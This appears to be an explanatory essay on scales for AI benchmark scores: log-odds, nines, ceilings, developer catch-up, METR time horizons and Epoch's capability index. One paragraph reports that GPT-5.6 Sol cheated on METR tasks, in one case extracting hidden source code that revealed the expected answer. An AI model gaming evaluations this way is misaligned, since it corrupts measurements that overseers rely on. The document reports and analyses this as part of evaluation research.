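The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)). The probit of p is the point on a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has a share p of the curve below it, so 50 percent has a probit of 0 and 84 percent has a probit of about 1. A third scale is the negative logarithm of the error rate, −log₁₀(1 − p), also called the number of nines, because 90 percent gives 1, 99 percent gives 2, and 99.9 percent gives 3.

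The table shows how much the same rises in score count for on each scale.

| Rise in score (percent) | Points | Log-odds | Probit | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.004 |
| 50 to 60 | 10 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 90 to 95 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 98 to 99 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

The rise from 50 to 60 percent is the largest in points and the smallest in log-odds and probits. It multiplies the odds of success by 1.5, while the rise from 98 to 99 percent roughly doubles them, from 49 to 99. Log-odds and probits are symmetric around 50 percent, so a rise from 1 to 2 percent is as large as one from 98 to 99. In nines, the rise from 1 to 2 percent is close to zero, because the error rate only falls from 99 to 98 percent.

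Each scale straightens a different curve. Log-odds straighten the logistic curve that results when ability rises steadily and the combined spread of item difficulty and luck is logistic. Probits straighten the curve that results when that spread is normal. On the earlier test, where difficulties were centred on 10 with a standard deviation of 2 and ability rose by one unit a year, the probit rises by exactly 0.5 every year. The yearly gain in log-odds grows from 0.81 just above the midpoint to 1.12 near the top. The gain in nines more than doubles over the same range, from 0.21 to 0.47, so a plot of nines would make steady improvement look like acceleration.

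Scores measured in nines rise in a straight line when models remove a constant share of their remaining errors each year. Models that halve their errors annually, scoring 50, 75, 87.5 and 93.75 percent, gain 0.30 nines every year. Their gains in log-odds are 1.10, 0.85 and 0.76, which looks like a slowdown. Well above 90 percent, the two scales nearly agree apart from their units, and one nine equals about 2.3 units of log-odds.

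The Gompertz curve that Fogelson and colleagues derived for accuracy against compute is also nearly a straight line at high accuracy when accuracy is measured in nines. With the exponent of 0.155 used earlier, each further nine would take about 2.8 million times as much compute. If compute grows 11.5-fold a year, as they estimate, each nine would take about six years.

Every steadily rising curve has a transformation that straightens it, so a straight line is more informative if the analyst chose the scale before seeing the data, or if the same scale also straightens the curves from other tests.

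### Ceilings, small samples and perfect scores

All three formulas assume that a perfect model would score 100 percent. Suppose a test has 100 items and the answer key is wrong on five of them, so a perfect model would score 95. A model that scores 94 has log-odds of ln(94/6), or 2.75, if the ceiling is 100. With a ceiling of 95, its log-odds are ln(94/1), or about 4.5, because it missed only one of the 95 sound items. For a model that scores 50, the same correction only raises the log-odds from 0 to 0.1. A rise from 90 to 94 percent adds 0.55 to the log-odds if the ceiling is 100 and 1.65 if it is 95, so using the wrong ceiling can shrink a late gain to a third of its size.

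The record score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. This is a gain of 0.35 in log-odds if the highest achievable score is 100 percent. OpenAI's audit implies a ceiling of about 84 percent, and with that ceiling the gain is 1.25, if the successes were genuine.

With a floor g and a ceiling c, the corrected log-odds are

ln((p − g)/(c − p)).

The floor matters most for weak models. On a test with four options per question, a score of 30 percent has log-odds of −0.85 before the correction and −2.6 after it. The formula is undefined if a model scores above the assumed ceiling or below the assumed floor, in which case the assumption or the score needs checking.

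Random error also grows when we stretch the scale. On a test of n items, the standard error of a percentage is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the standard error of the log-odds is approximately 1/√(np(1 − p)). For 100 items:

| Score (percent) | Standard error in points | Standard error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.0 | 0.20 |
| 94 | 2.4 | 0.42 |
| 99 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Near the top of the scale, sampling error shrinks in percentage points, which makes high scores look precise, but it grows in log-odds. A score of 94 out of 100 is compatible with a true success rate of about 88 to 97 percent, or log-odds from 1.9 to 3.6. If the answer key is wrong on five of the six questions marked incorrect, the model got 94 of the other 95 questions right, which gives log-odds of 4.5. One more correct answer would make its log-odds infinite.

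Scores of 0 and 100 percent have infinite log-odds, so analysts move extreme scores inwards before converting them. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treated every benchmark score above 99.5 percent as 99.5, and every score below 0.5 percent as 0.5. The choice of cut-off also affects the distance between a perfect model and a nearly perfect one. With the paper's cut-off, a perfect score has log-odds of 5.3, compared with 4.6 for a score of 99 percent. Raising the upper cut-off to 99.9 percent would increase the log-odds of a perfect score to 6.9.

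### Do transformed scores predict better?

Despite these problems, log-odds could be worth using if they led to better forecasts. The idea of predicting many kinds of test from a few shared abilities, through a logistic curve, owes much to Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected the scores of 77 publicly available models on standard benchmarks and reduced them to three numbers per model, called principal components. These are weighted sums of the scores, chosen to capture as much as possible of the differences between models. Together they accounted for about 97 percent of the variation. To predict a model's error rate on a new task, Ruan and colleagues used

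error = h/(1 + e^(−(β·S + α))),

where S holds the model's three numbers, β their weights for that task, and α a constant. The factor h is the highest possible error rate. They let it vary between 0.8 and 1, which allows for an accuracy floor of up to 20 percent, but the formula assumes a ceiling of 100.

Ruan and colleagues normally fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, and tested it on 30 models trained with more. The tasks included four that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. For the arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter so that the fitting data wouldn't include many models with near-perfect scores. The three numbers predicted the stronger models' scores much better than training compute did. They also published their fitted curves in May 2024,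 and the curves gave reasonable forecasts for 20 models released over the next four months.

This shows that a logistic curve can extrapolate well, but not that it extrapolates better than a straight line, because the comparison was between different quantities on the horizontal axis. Ruan and colleagues applied the logistic formula only to the task being predicted. The three numbers came from ordinary scores with the average subtracted, although Fogelson and colleagues describe those scores as logit-transformed.

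Zheng and colleagues compared the two shapes directly, using EdgeBench, the set of long tasks from the previous section, and AutoLab, a similar benchmark of research and engineering work. Both record how an agent's best score grows during a run. They used a model's scores on 29 other benchmarks to predict its average score in each of ten task categories as a function of computing time. One version treated the score as linear in the logarithm of time, and the other treated the log-odds of the score as linear. In the log-odds version, doubling the time multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor. If the factor is 1.23, a model at 50 percent rises to 55 percent, and a model at 90 percent rises to about 92 percent.

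They fitted both versions to the earlier part of the runs and predicted the rest. The typical error (root mean square, averaged over categories) was 2.83 points for the straight line and 2.50 for the logistic curve. The logistic curve did better in eight of the ten categories. Assuming no further improvement after the last fitted score gave an error of 3.10. Nearly half of the logistic curve's advantage over the straight line came from one category of five puzzle-like tasks, where the error fell from 5.86 to 4.28 points. Without that category, the average errors would have been about 2.49 for the straight line and 2.30 for the logistic curve. The experiment had only four or five models per category and followed them over hours, not over successive releases, so it is modest evidence for using log-odds in a chart of frontier scores.

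Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) made a larger comparison in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, using 2,604 published scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the rest, using seven score transformations with each of twelve prediction methods. The ten most accurate combinations all used log-odds, probits or ranks. The best method that could fill in every missing score had a median error of 4.62 points with either log-odds or probits.

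Predicting from each model's rank on each benchmark came very close, at 4.66 points, even though ranks discard the sizes of the gaps between scores. Log-odds may therefore predict well mainly because, like ranks, they spread out models that crowd together near the floor or ceiling.

The advantage also depends on the task. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) looks for a small set of benchmarks whose scores predict the others, and reports that log-odds didn't help the selection rules that aim for broad coverage. If most scores lie between 20 and 80 percent, we would expect the conversion to make little difference anyway, because log-odds are nearly linear in the score over that range.

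### Closing gaps and widening gaps

The choice of scale can also decide whether one developer appears to be catching up with another. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach and colleagues) compares two developers that start with equal compute budgets. The leading developer spends more every year, while the "meek" one keeps its budget fixed. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better algorithms. Under the paper's main assumptions, the difference in their training loss peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks towards zero. With an older estimate of how loss falls with compute, it peaks after about ten years.

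Fogelson and colleagues generalise this to other measures of performance. Let P(C) be a measure that never falls as compute C rises and that changes smoothly. Here C is effective compute, which includes gains from better algorithms. Two developers start with the same amount C₀. The fast one multiplies it by b each year and the slow one by a smaller factor a, which is still greater than 1. The question is whether the gap

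P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

goes to zero as the number of years t grows.

If P is bounded above, the gap between the two developers' results always goes to zero, because both keep rising towards the same limit, the lowest number that P never exceeds. The fast developer gets close to it sooner, and then has almost nothing left to gain while the slow one catches up. This is true of every percentage score, whatever the test measures.

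If P has no upper bound, the gap goes to zero only if P grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, so that P(C)/log log C goes to zero. After many years, the logarithms of the two developers' compute are roughly t ln b and t ln a, which have a fixed ratio. Taking the logarithm again turns that ratio into a fixed difference. With Fogelson and colleagues' growth estimates, b is about 11.5 and a about 3.8, so the ratio is 1.8 and the difference settles at 0.6. A measure that grows like log log C therefore keeps a constant gap, while one that grows like log C has a gap that widens by about 1.1 units every year.

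This result for unbounded measures requires that the rate at which P rises per unit of log log C eventually stops alternating between increasing and decreasing. Otherwise, P could grow in one-unit jumps that become ever rarer. Its average growth would be slow enough for convergence, but the gap between developers would reopen each time the fast one made a jump and last until the slow one made it too. Fogelson and colleagues also show that the results hold if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, though convergence takes longer.

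Suppose a score follows a logistic curve and the fast developer gains one unit of log-odds a year, starting from −4. At the growth rates above, the slow developer gains about 0.55 units a year.

| Year | Fast (percent) | Slow (percent) | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 50 | 14 | 36 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 88 | 33 | 55 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 98 | 60 | 38 | 3.6 |
| 12 | 100 | 93 | 7 | 5.4 |

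By year 12, the gap between the two developers has nearly closed or is wider than ever, depending on the scale. From year 6 to year 12, it shrinks from 55 points to 7 but doubles in log-odds. The slow developer's model makes six times as many errors as the leader's in year 6 and about 200 times as many in year 12. Its lag in time also grows, because in any year it scores what the leader scored when only 55 percent of that time had passed. In year 12, it is more than five years behind.

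Games offer a familiar case. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, a player of strength u beats a player of strength v with probability

u/(u + v).

Players of strength 10, 100 and 1,000 win 91, 99 and 99.9 percent of their games against an opponent of strength 1. Their win rates converge, although their strengths move further apart and each still beats the next weaker one 91 percent of the time. The Elo ratings used in chess are logarithms of this strength. Studies of board games such as Hex and Connect Four, which Fogelson and colleagues cite, found that Elo rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, so strength grows as a power of compute. That growth may have a limit, since a program that plays perfectly can't improve. Any cheap smartphone now has a chess program strong enough to beat human champions, but being stronger still matters when playing the best other program.

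The evidence that cheap AI models are catching up has the same ambiguity. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had come much closer to the best models overall on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. When they compared models by size instead of price, the gap seemed constant or growing. They acknowledge that convergence on a nearly saturated benchmark may reflect the limits of the task rather than convergence in general ability. The theorem predicts that the gap in points will shrink when both models are near the ceiling of any bounded score, so a shrinking gap there can't show whether the weaker developer is catching up more broadly.

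### Compute controls and dangerous capabilities

Fogelson and colleagues draw policy conclusions from this distinction. Export controls on advanced chips are meant to hold back a rival by slowing the growth of its compute. The controls can preserve a lasting lead if what matters has no upper bound, such as strength against an equally ambitious opponent. But if performance above some level adds little, they only delay the rival, as long as its effective compute keeps growing. Analysts could also find the gap between the United States and China widening on one measure and narrowing on a closely related one, so they would need to say which measure reflects the benefit or danger they have in mind.

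Many dangerous uses of AI depend on a fixed level of skill. Once a model can reliably help a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, further improvement may add little to the danger. Fogelson and colleagues infer that many developers with small budgets may eventually reach such a level, even if only the leaders can reach it today. This holds even if the skill has no upper limit, because a developer whose compute keeps growing will pass any fixed level that compute can reach. Other parts of the danger depend on a contest between attackers and defenders. More compute may keep increasing the number of targets an attacker can hit, or how well an attack adapts to active defenders, but the defenders' models improve too.

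These theorems concern the distant future and give no date for convergence. In the table above, the gap in points grows for about six years before it starts to close. A delay of several years may be all a government wants from export controls, if it uses the time to prepare defences. The theorems also assume that both developers follow the same curve. If the leader keeps its best algorithms secret, Fogelson and colleagues expect the slow developer to take longer but still catch up, as long as some progress is shared. But if secret data raised the leader's own limit, the two would no longer be approaching the same number.

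### Matching the scale to the purpose

For the insurer with 1,000 claims of equal value, the ordinary percentage is still the right scale. A rise from 99 to 99.9 percent means nine more claims handled, which is worth less than a rise from 60 to 62 percent. Converting the scores to log-odds would exaggerate the benefit of the rise to 99.9 percent.

Counting nines is useful to someone who runs a system many times without checking each result. If a program makes 10,000 payments a day, the same rise from 99 to 99.9 percent cuts daily failures from 100 to 10. But ordinary benchmarks can rarely measure such reliability. To show with 95 percent confidence that a failure rate is below 0.1 percent, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, and each further nine takes ten times as many. If the answer key is wrong on 1 percent of the items, even a perfect model will appear to have only two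 nines.

Neither scale measures how bad the failures are. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a model that misbehaves on a share ε of test tasks, while the damage from each case grows by a factor r every year as models become more capable. Expected harm after t years is then proportional to ε × rᵗ. If the rate of misbehaviour halves every year but the damage per incident triples, expected harm grows by half every year, even though the benchmark shows steady improvement. Estimating that harm requires measuring the damage separately, because it can't be calculated from the pass rate.

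## Task length as an unbounded measure

Log-odds have no upper limit, but their units mean nothing outside the test. METR, a research non-profit, uses working time instead. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

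### From pass rates to hours

METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR times skilled professionals on the tasks and defines a task's length, t, as the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that there are typically about four attempts per task. For the 29 percent of tasks without valid human times, METR uses an expert's estimate.

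Each AI model then tries each task six times, and METR fits the curve

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t),

where p is the chance of success, h is the model's horizon, and β is how much the log-odds fall when a task gets twice as long. When t equals h, the right side is zero and the chance is 50 percent. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.6. Its chances on tasks of one, two, four and eight hours are 65, 50, 35 and 23 percent. Its 80 percent horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times out of five, is only about 24 minutes.

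This is the formula behind Epoch AI's index, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. Using human time makes the result depend less on the mix of tasks than a percentage does. If METR added 50 more one-hour tasks, every model's percentage solved would change, but its horizon should stay about the same, because a task's length doesn't depend on the rest of the suite. This works only to the extent that human time predicts how hard a task is for a model.

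A horizon measures task length by the time people need, not the time the model spends working, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and the odds on individual tasks can be very different. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

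### Only five very long tasks

There is no longest possible task, so a horizon has no formal ceiling, but the estimates come from a finite set of tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, raising the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five take 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the enlarged set "nearly saturated".

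If a model solved every task, the best-fitting horizon would be infinite, just as a perfect score has infinite log-odds. Well before that, the estimate starts to depend on a handful of tasks. A model that solved the five longest tasks, with one attempt at each, could have a true success rate on such tasks of anywhere from about 55 to 100 percent. Extra attempts at the same tasks help less than we might expect, because their results tend to agree. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83 percent of sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the 60 percent that independent runs would produce.

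The uncertainty grew quickly in 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55. When METR added that result to its chart on 8 May, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

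In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon depended mostly on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent horizon (hours) | 95 percent interval (hours) |
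|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | Over 270 | None reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement, and relied partly on other benchmarks to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

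METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Longer tasks raise the upper limit of what can be measured, but there is still a limit.

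In the update, METR also tested judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A suite of only tasks that a program can mark would probably miss both weaknesses.

### Six points per doubling

The horizon chart looks very different if we plot the percentage of tasks solved instead. On METR's suite, the logarithm of the horizon is close to a linear function of that percentage, and each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 percentage points. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) had similarly reported that accuracy on HCAST, the collection that supplies most of the suite, was enough to predict the straight line in log horizon.

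This follows largely from the method. If every task counts equally and β is fixed, the best-fitting h is the one at which the expected number of successes equals the actual number. Two models with the same total then get the same horizon, whichever tasks they solved. METR gives related tasks less weight and fits a separate β for each model, so this holds only approximately.

Because each model's curve has its own slope, a model's horizon can fall when it succeeds on more tasks. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes in the data lowers its horizon by about 25 percent. The added successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50 percent at a shorter length.

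The figure of 6 points per doubling depends on the lengths of the tasks. At that rate, 100 points cover about 17 doublings, roughly the range from one second to 30 hours. In a hypothetical suite, tasks are spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, and each model solves exactly the tasks shorter than its horizon. If the best models solve 59, 71, 83 and 95 percent in successive years, their horizons are about 15 minutes, one hour, four hours and 16 hours. The score rises by 12 points a year while the horizon quadruples. The horizon could quadruple again to 64 hours, but the suite couldn't measure that because its score can't exceed 100 percent.

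The same results therefore grow linearly when measured as a percentage and exponentially when measured as task length. According to Lee, the estimated horizon for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, the previous leader, released two months earlier. If ability is proportional to the horizon, those two months brought as much progress as the whole earlier history of AI. The percentage score rose by about 6 points over the same period.

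### Is time the natural scale?

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives a reason to measure capability by task length. AI agents often seem to have the knowledge and skill for each step of a task but struggle to complete many steps in sequence, so task length is close to what limits them. The time experts needed for a task also strongly predicted whether models succeeded. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can do jobs twice as long seems, in one practical sense, twice as useful. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons differed.

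Other people argue that the exponential comes from how human completion times behave. As a task gets harder for someone, the time it takes them grows by multiplication rather than addition. A common psychometric model of response times is

ln t = d − k,

where d is the difficulty of the task and k is the person's ability. If an AI model of ability a succeeds half the time on tasks of difficulty a, its horizon is e^(a − k). When a rises by the same amount every year, the horizon grows exponentially, even though the model is improving at a constant rate.

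Several findings fit this account. Response times in psychological tests, from simple reactions to long online tests, tend to follow a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than its contractors on tasks taken from maintaining METR's code. The length of a task therefore depends on who does it, and few people would conclude that the engineers were ten times as able.

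This evidence explains why human times spread over such a wide range, but it doesn't prove that the logarithm is the true scale of ability. As with the three scales for a single benchmark, a formula that divides difficulty by ability would fit the same times equally well.

The economic argument can be tested because it makes a claim about useful work. Doubling a horizon from four hours to eight mainly adds jobs that come in pieces of about that length, and their value depends on how many there are. METR's studies found that AI at first slowed software engineers down by about 20 percent and later sped them up by about 20 percent, though the second figure has many caveats. Over roughly the same period, horizons grew from about one hour to five. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data on its internal work to argue that the length of task the company's models complete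 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If so, a horizon measured on self-contained tasks is a poor guide to messier work, although the slower growth could still be exponential.

METR has also tried money as the unit. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and human labour buy the same improvement. METR applied it to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent an estimated $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed, and the six AI models tested had horizons between zero and $3,300. This method avoids pass marks because training time and money are both ratio scales. But the $2,500 figure is very uncertain, because it rests on interviews with two contributors and estimates by an AI model.

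### The October 2026 re-analysis

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian, both statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 using METR's data on 26 AI models and 228 tasks. They compared four statistical models:

- METR's original formula, with a separate slope for each AI
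- a version METR had also tried, with one slope for all of them
- the shared slope with a flexible rising curve, f(log₂ t), in place of log₂ t
- a version that also gives each task its own difficulty, scattered around that curve, and allows for similarities among related tasks and repeated runs

To see which model predicted best, they divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. Both models with the flexible curve beat the shared-slope version on all 12 accuracy measures, and the shared-slope version beat METR's original on 11. For most individual AIs, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the evidence for the new models comes mainly from the pooled results.

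The flexible curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI, so a small gain in ability lets a model complete most of them, which raises its horizon sharply. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases that look equally large on METR's chart. The re-analysis substantially changed the horizon estimates for six models that METR had placed between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95 percent confidence intervals.

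For the strongest models, the new curves nearly match the old one. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. None of the fits use release dates, so the trend isn't built into the formula.

They also plotted the fourth model's ability estimate for each AI, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and better than the fourth model's own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability in log-odds than of task length, which is consistent with the nearly straight line between log horizon and percentage solved. If so, adding longer tasks could change the results, because difficulty might rise faster or more slowly with human time beyond 30 hours.

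Nguyen and Fithian took METR's human times as given. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the times come from a very small and biased sample of people. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in the times would matter. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 percent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same.

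An error that varies with task length would be more serious. If METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people, the times for those tasks would be too short relative to those for easy tasks, and the chart would understate how fast horizons have grown. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data and asked METR for the necessary records.

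## Joining many tests into one long scale

METR's horizons depend on a single collection of tasks, and the strongest models have nearly exhausted it. We can follow progress for longer by joining tests that already exist. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, but new ones usually appear before then. Some models take both the old test and the new one, and those models' scores on the two tests show how much harder the new one is.

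The *Rosetta Stone* paper behind Epoch AI's index, the ECI, gives an example of the problem. The early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, though GPT-2 was much better. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. Neither test can rank all four models, but a chain of tests of intermediate difficulty could.

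Ho and colleagues link the tests with the formula used earlier for WeirdML and ARC-AGI,

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

with C for capability, D for difficulty and α for slope. Nobody knows any of these numbers in advance. The method looks for the set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduces all the scores at once.

### Three models and two tests

A small case can be solved by hand. Model A scores 27 percent on an easy test. Model B scores 88 percent on the easy test and 27 percent on a hard one. Model C takes only the hard test and scores 73 percent. Converting a score to log-odds undoes the logistic curve and leaves

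ln(p/(1 − p)) = α(C − D).

The log-odds of 27, 73 and 88 percent are about −1, 1 and 2. We can choose the scale's zero point and unit size, so we give the easy test a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. That puts A at −1 and B at 2. If the hard test also has a slope of 1, B's score of 27 percent puts the test one unit above B, at 3, and C's score of 73 percent puts C one unit above the test, at 4. A and C are therefore five units apart, although they have never taken the same test.

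But we had to assume the slope of the hard test, because one shared model isn't enough to determine it. From B's score we know only that α(2 − D) = −1, which holds for a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 3, but also for a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 2.5. To find the slope, we need a second model that has taken both tests. Suppose A also takes the hard test. The table shows what we could conclude from each of three possible results.

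| A's score on the hard test (percent) | Slope | Difficulty | Capability of C | Gap between B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 1 |

If the hard test has 100 items, A solves about eight, two, or none of them. B and C, the two strongest models, have the same scores in every row, yet the estimated gap between them varies fourfold because it depends on how many items A happened to solve near the floor of the test, where scores are least reliable. Adding more models makes the estimate steadier, but it still depends on models that have taken both old and new tests and scored well away from the floor and ceiling on each.

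### 179 models and 38 benchmarks

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself under uniform conditions and collected the other scores from outside sources. The researchers left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, and their main analysis used only data from 2023 onwards. They then found the values that gave the smallest squared errors, with a mild penalty on extreme values (called regularisation).

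The paper's scale needs two conventions, as ours did, because its zero and unit are both arbitrary. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty. The paper fixes the zero by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0, and the unit by giving it a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Using another benchmark as the anchor made little difference to the results.

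The formula's predicted scores are typically off by about 10 percentage points. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts for 81 percent of the variation on average. It fits some other benchmarks less well. For example, Claude models score higher than predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, where models work out where a photograph was taken. The estimated difficulties of the newest tests are probably too high, because few models have yet done well on them.

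In an appendix, Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent. The two fit about equally well, with the straight line accounting for 86.8 percent of the variation in scores and the logistic curve for 86.4 percent. The choice therefore matters little if we only want to predict scores. But the two shapes imply different distances between models, and we can't tell from the data which is right. On the logistic curve, going from 50 to 73 percent takes the same gain in capability as going from 73 to 88. On the straight line, the first step takes about one and a half times as much as the second.

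### From 0.55 units to 14 points a year

The capability of the best models rose roughly in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67). The fit doesn't use release dates, so the method doesn't force this trend. Randomly removing benchmarks gave a similar rate, with a median of 0.54 over 100 trials. Adding the sparser data from before 2023 lowered the rate to 0.42.

Fitting a line with one bend to the main data puts the bend in April 2024. Capability grew by 0.35 units a year before the bend and by 0.69 after it, 1.95 times as fast. Ho and colleagues had built their detector to report an acceleration when the later slope is at least double the earlier one, so this result narrowly missed the threshold.

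They also tested the detector on simulated data. When all models began improving twice as fast, it detected the change within two or three months at moderate noise. When the rate of improvement stayed the same, it still reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 percent depending on the noise and the period observed. At the average rate, even if the detector never missed a real acceleration, a report of one should multiply the odds that it happened by only about 2.6. If the simulations resemble the real data, a ratio of 1.95 would appear more than a third of the time even with steady progress, so showing an acceleration requires other evidence.

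Epoch AI has since rebuilt the index with Bayesian statistics, which produce a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit. The formula for the expected score is the same, but every benchmark now has its own level of noise. As Epoch AI describes it, the noise has a standard deviation of

2σ√(μ(1 − μ)),

where μ is the expected score and σ is the noise at 50 percent. If σ is 10 points, the noise falls to 6 points at an expected score of 90 percent and 2 points at 99. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent (after adjustment for floors and ceilings). The index has no maximum in principle, but this rule means that Epoch AI must keep finding tests that the best models haven't finished.

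The new version of the scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two scores therefore have no margin of error, and the interval for any other model describes its position relative to them. The two models were 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 points on the new one. The growth of 0.55 units a year becomes 13 points, and the rates before and after the break become about 8 and 16. Epoch AI found nearly the same rates in a separate analysis going back to December 2021, with 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards.

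According to Epoch AI's latest trend, based on scores from 1 September 2026, reasoning models such as o1 have gained 14 points a year since the first appeared in September 2024. The best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has the highest score in the data, at 162.5 with a 90 percent interval from 159 to 166.

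### Where the equal intervals come from

Epoch AI's guide describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The guide adds that other things we care about needn't be linear in ECI points. The equal steps come from using the logistic curve as the link function, which relates capability to score. As the test with the straight line showed, another link function can fit equally well and space the models differently.

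The method also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. This assumption lets us distinguish a steep test from a large gap between models. If each test could have any rising curve, we could stretch or compress parts of the capability scale and adjust all the curves to match. Some statistical methods, such as Mokken scaling, assume only that each curve rises, but they give the order of the models without the distances between them.

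The unit would have a firmer meaning if all benchmarks had the same slope. One unit of capability would then change the log-odds of success by the same amount on every test, just as a lead of 100 rating points in chess implies the same odds against any opponent. But the slopes in the index vary widely, so ten ECI points multiply the odds of success by about 2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI. Even with equal slopes, the unit would measure success at answering benchmark questions, and a model whose odds of solving mathematics problems had doubled wouldn't necessarily be twice as good at mathematics.

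The choice of curve may hardly matter, because the index is so close to a simple ranking. If we number the models from worst to best, their ranks correlate about 0.97 with their ECI scores. A different smooth link function would probably only move particular models a little closer together or further apart.

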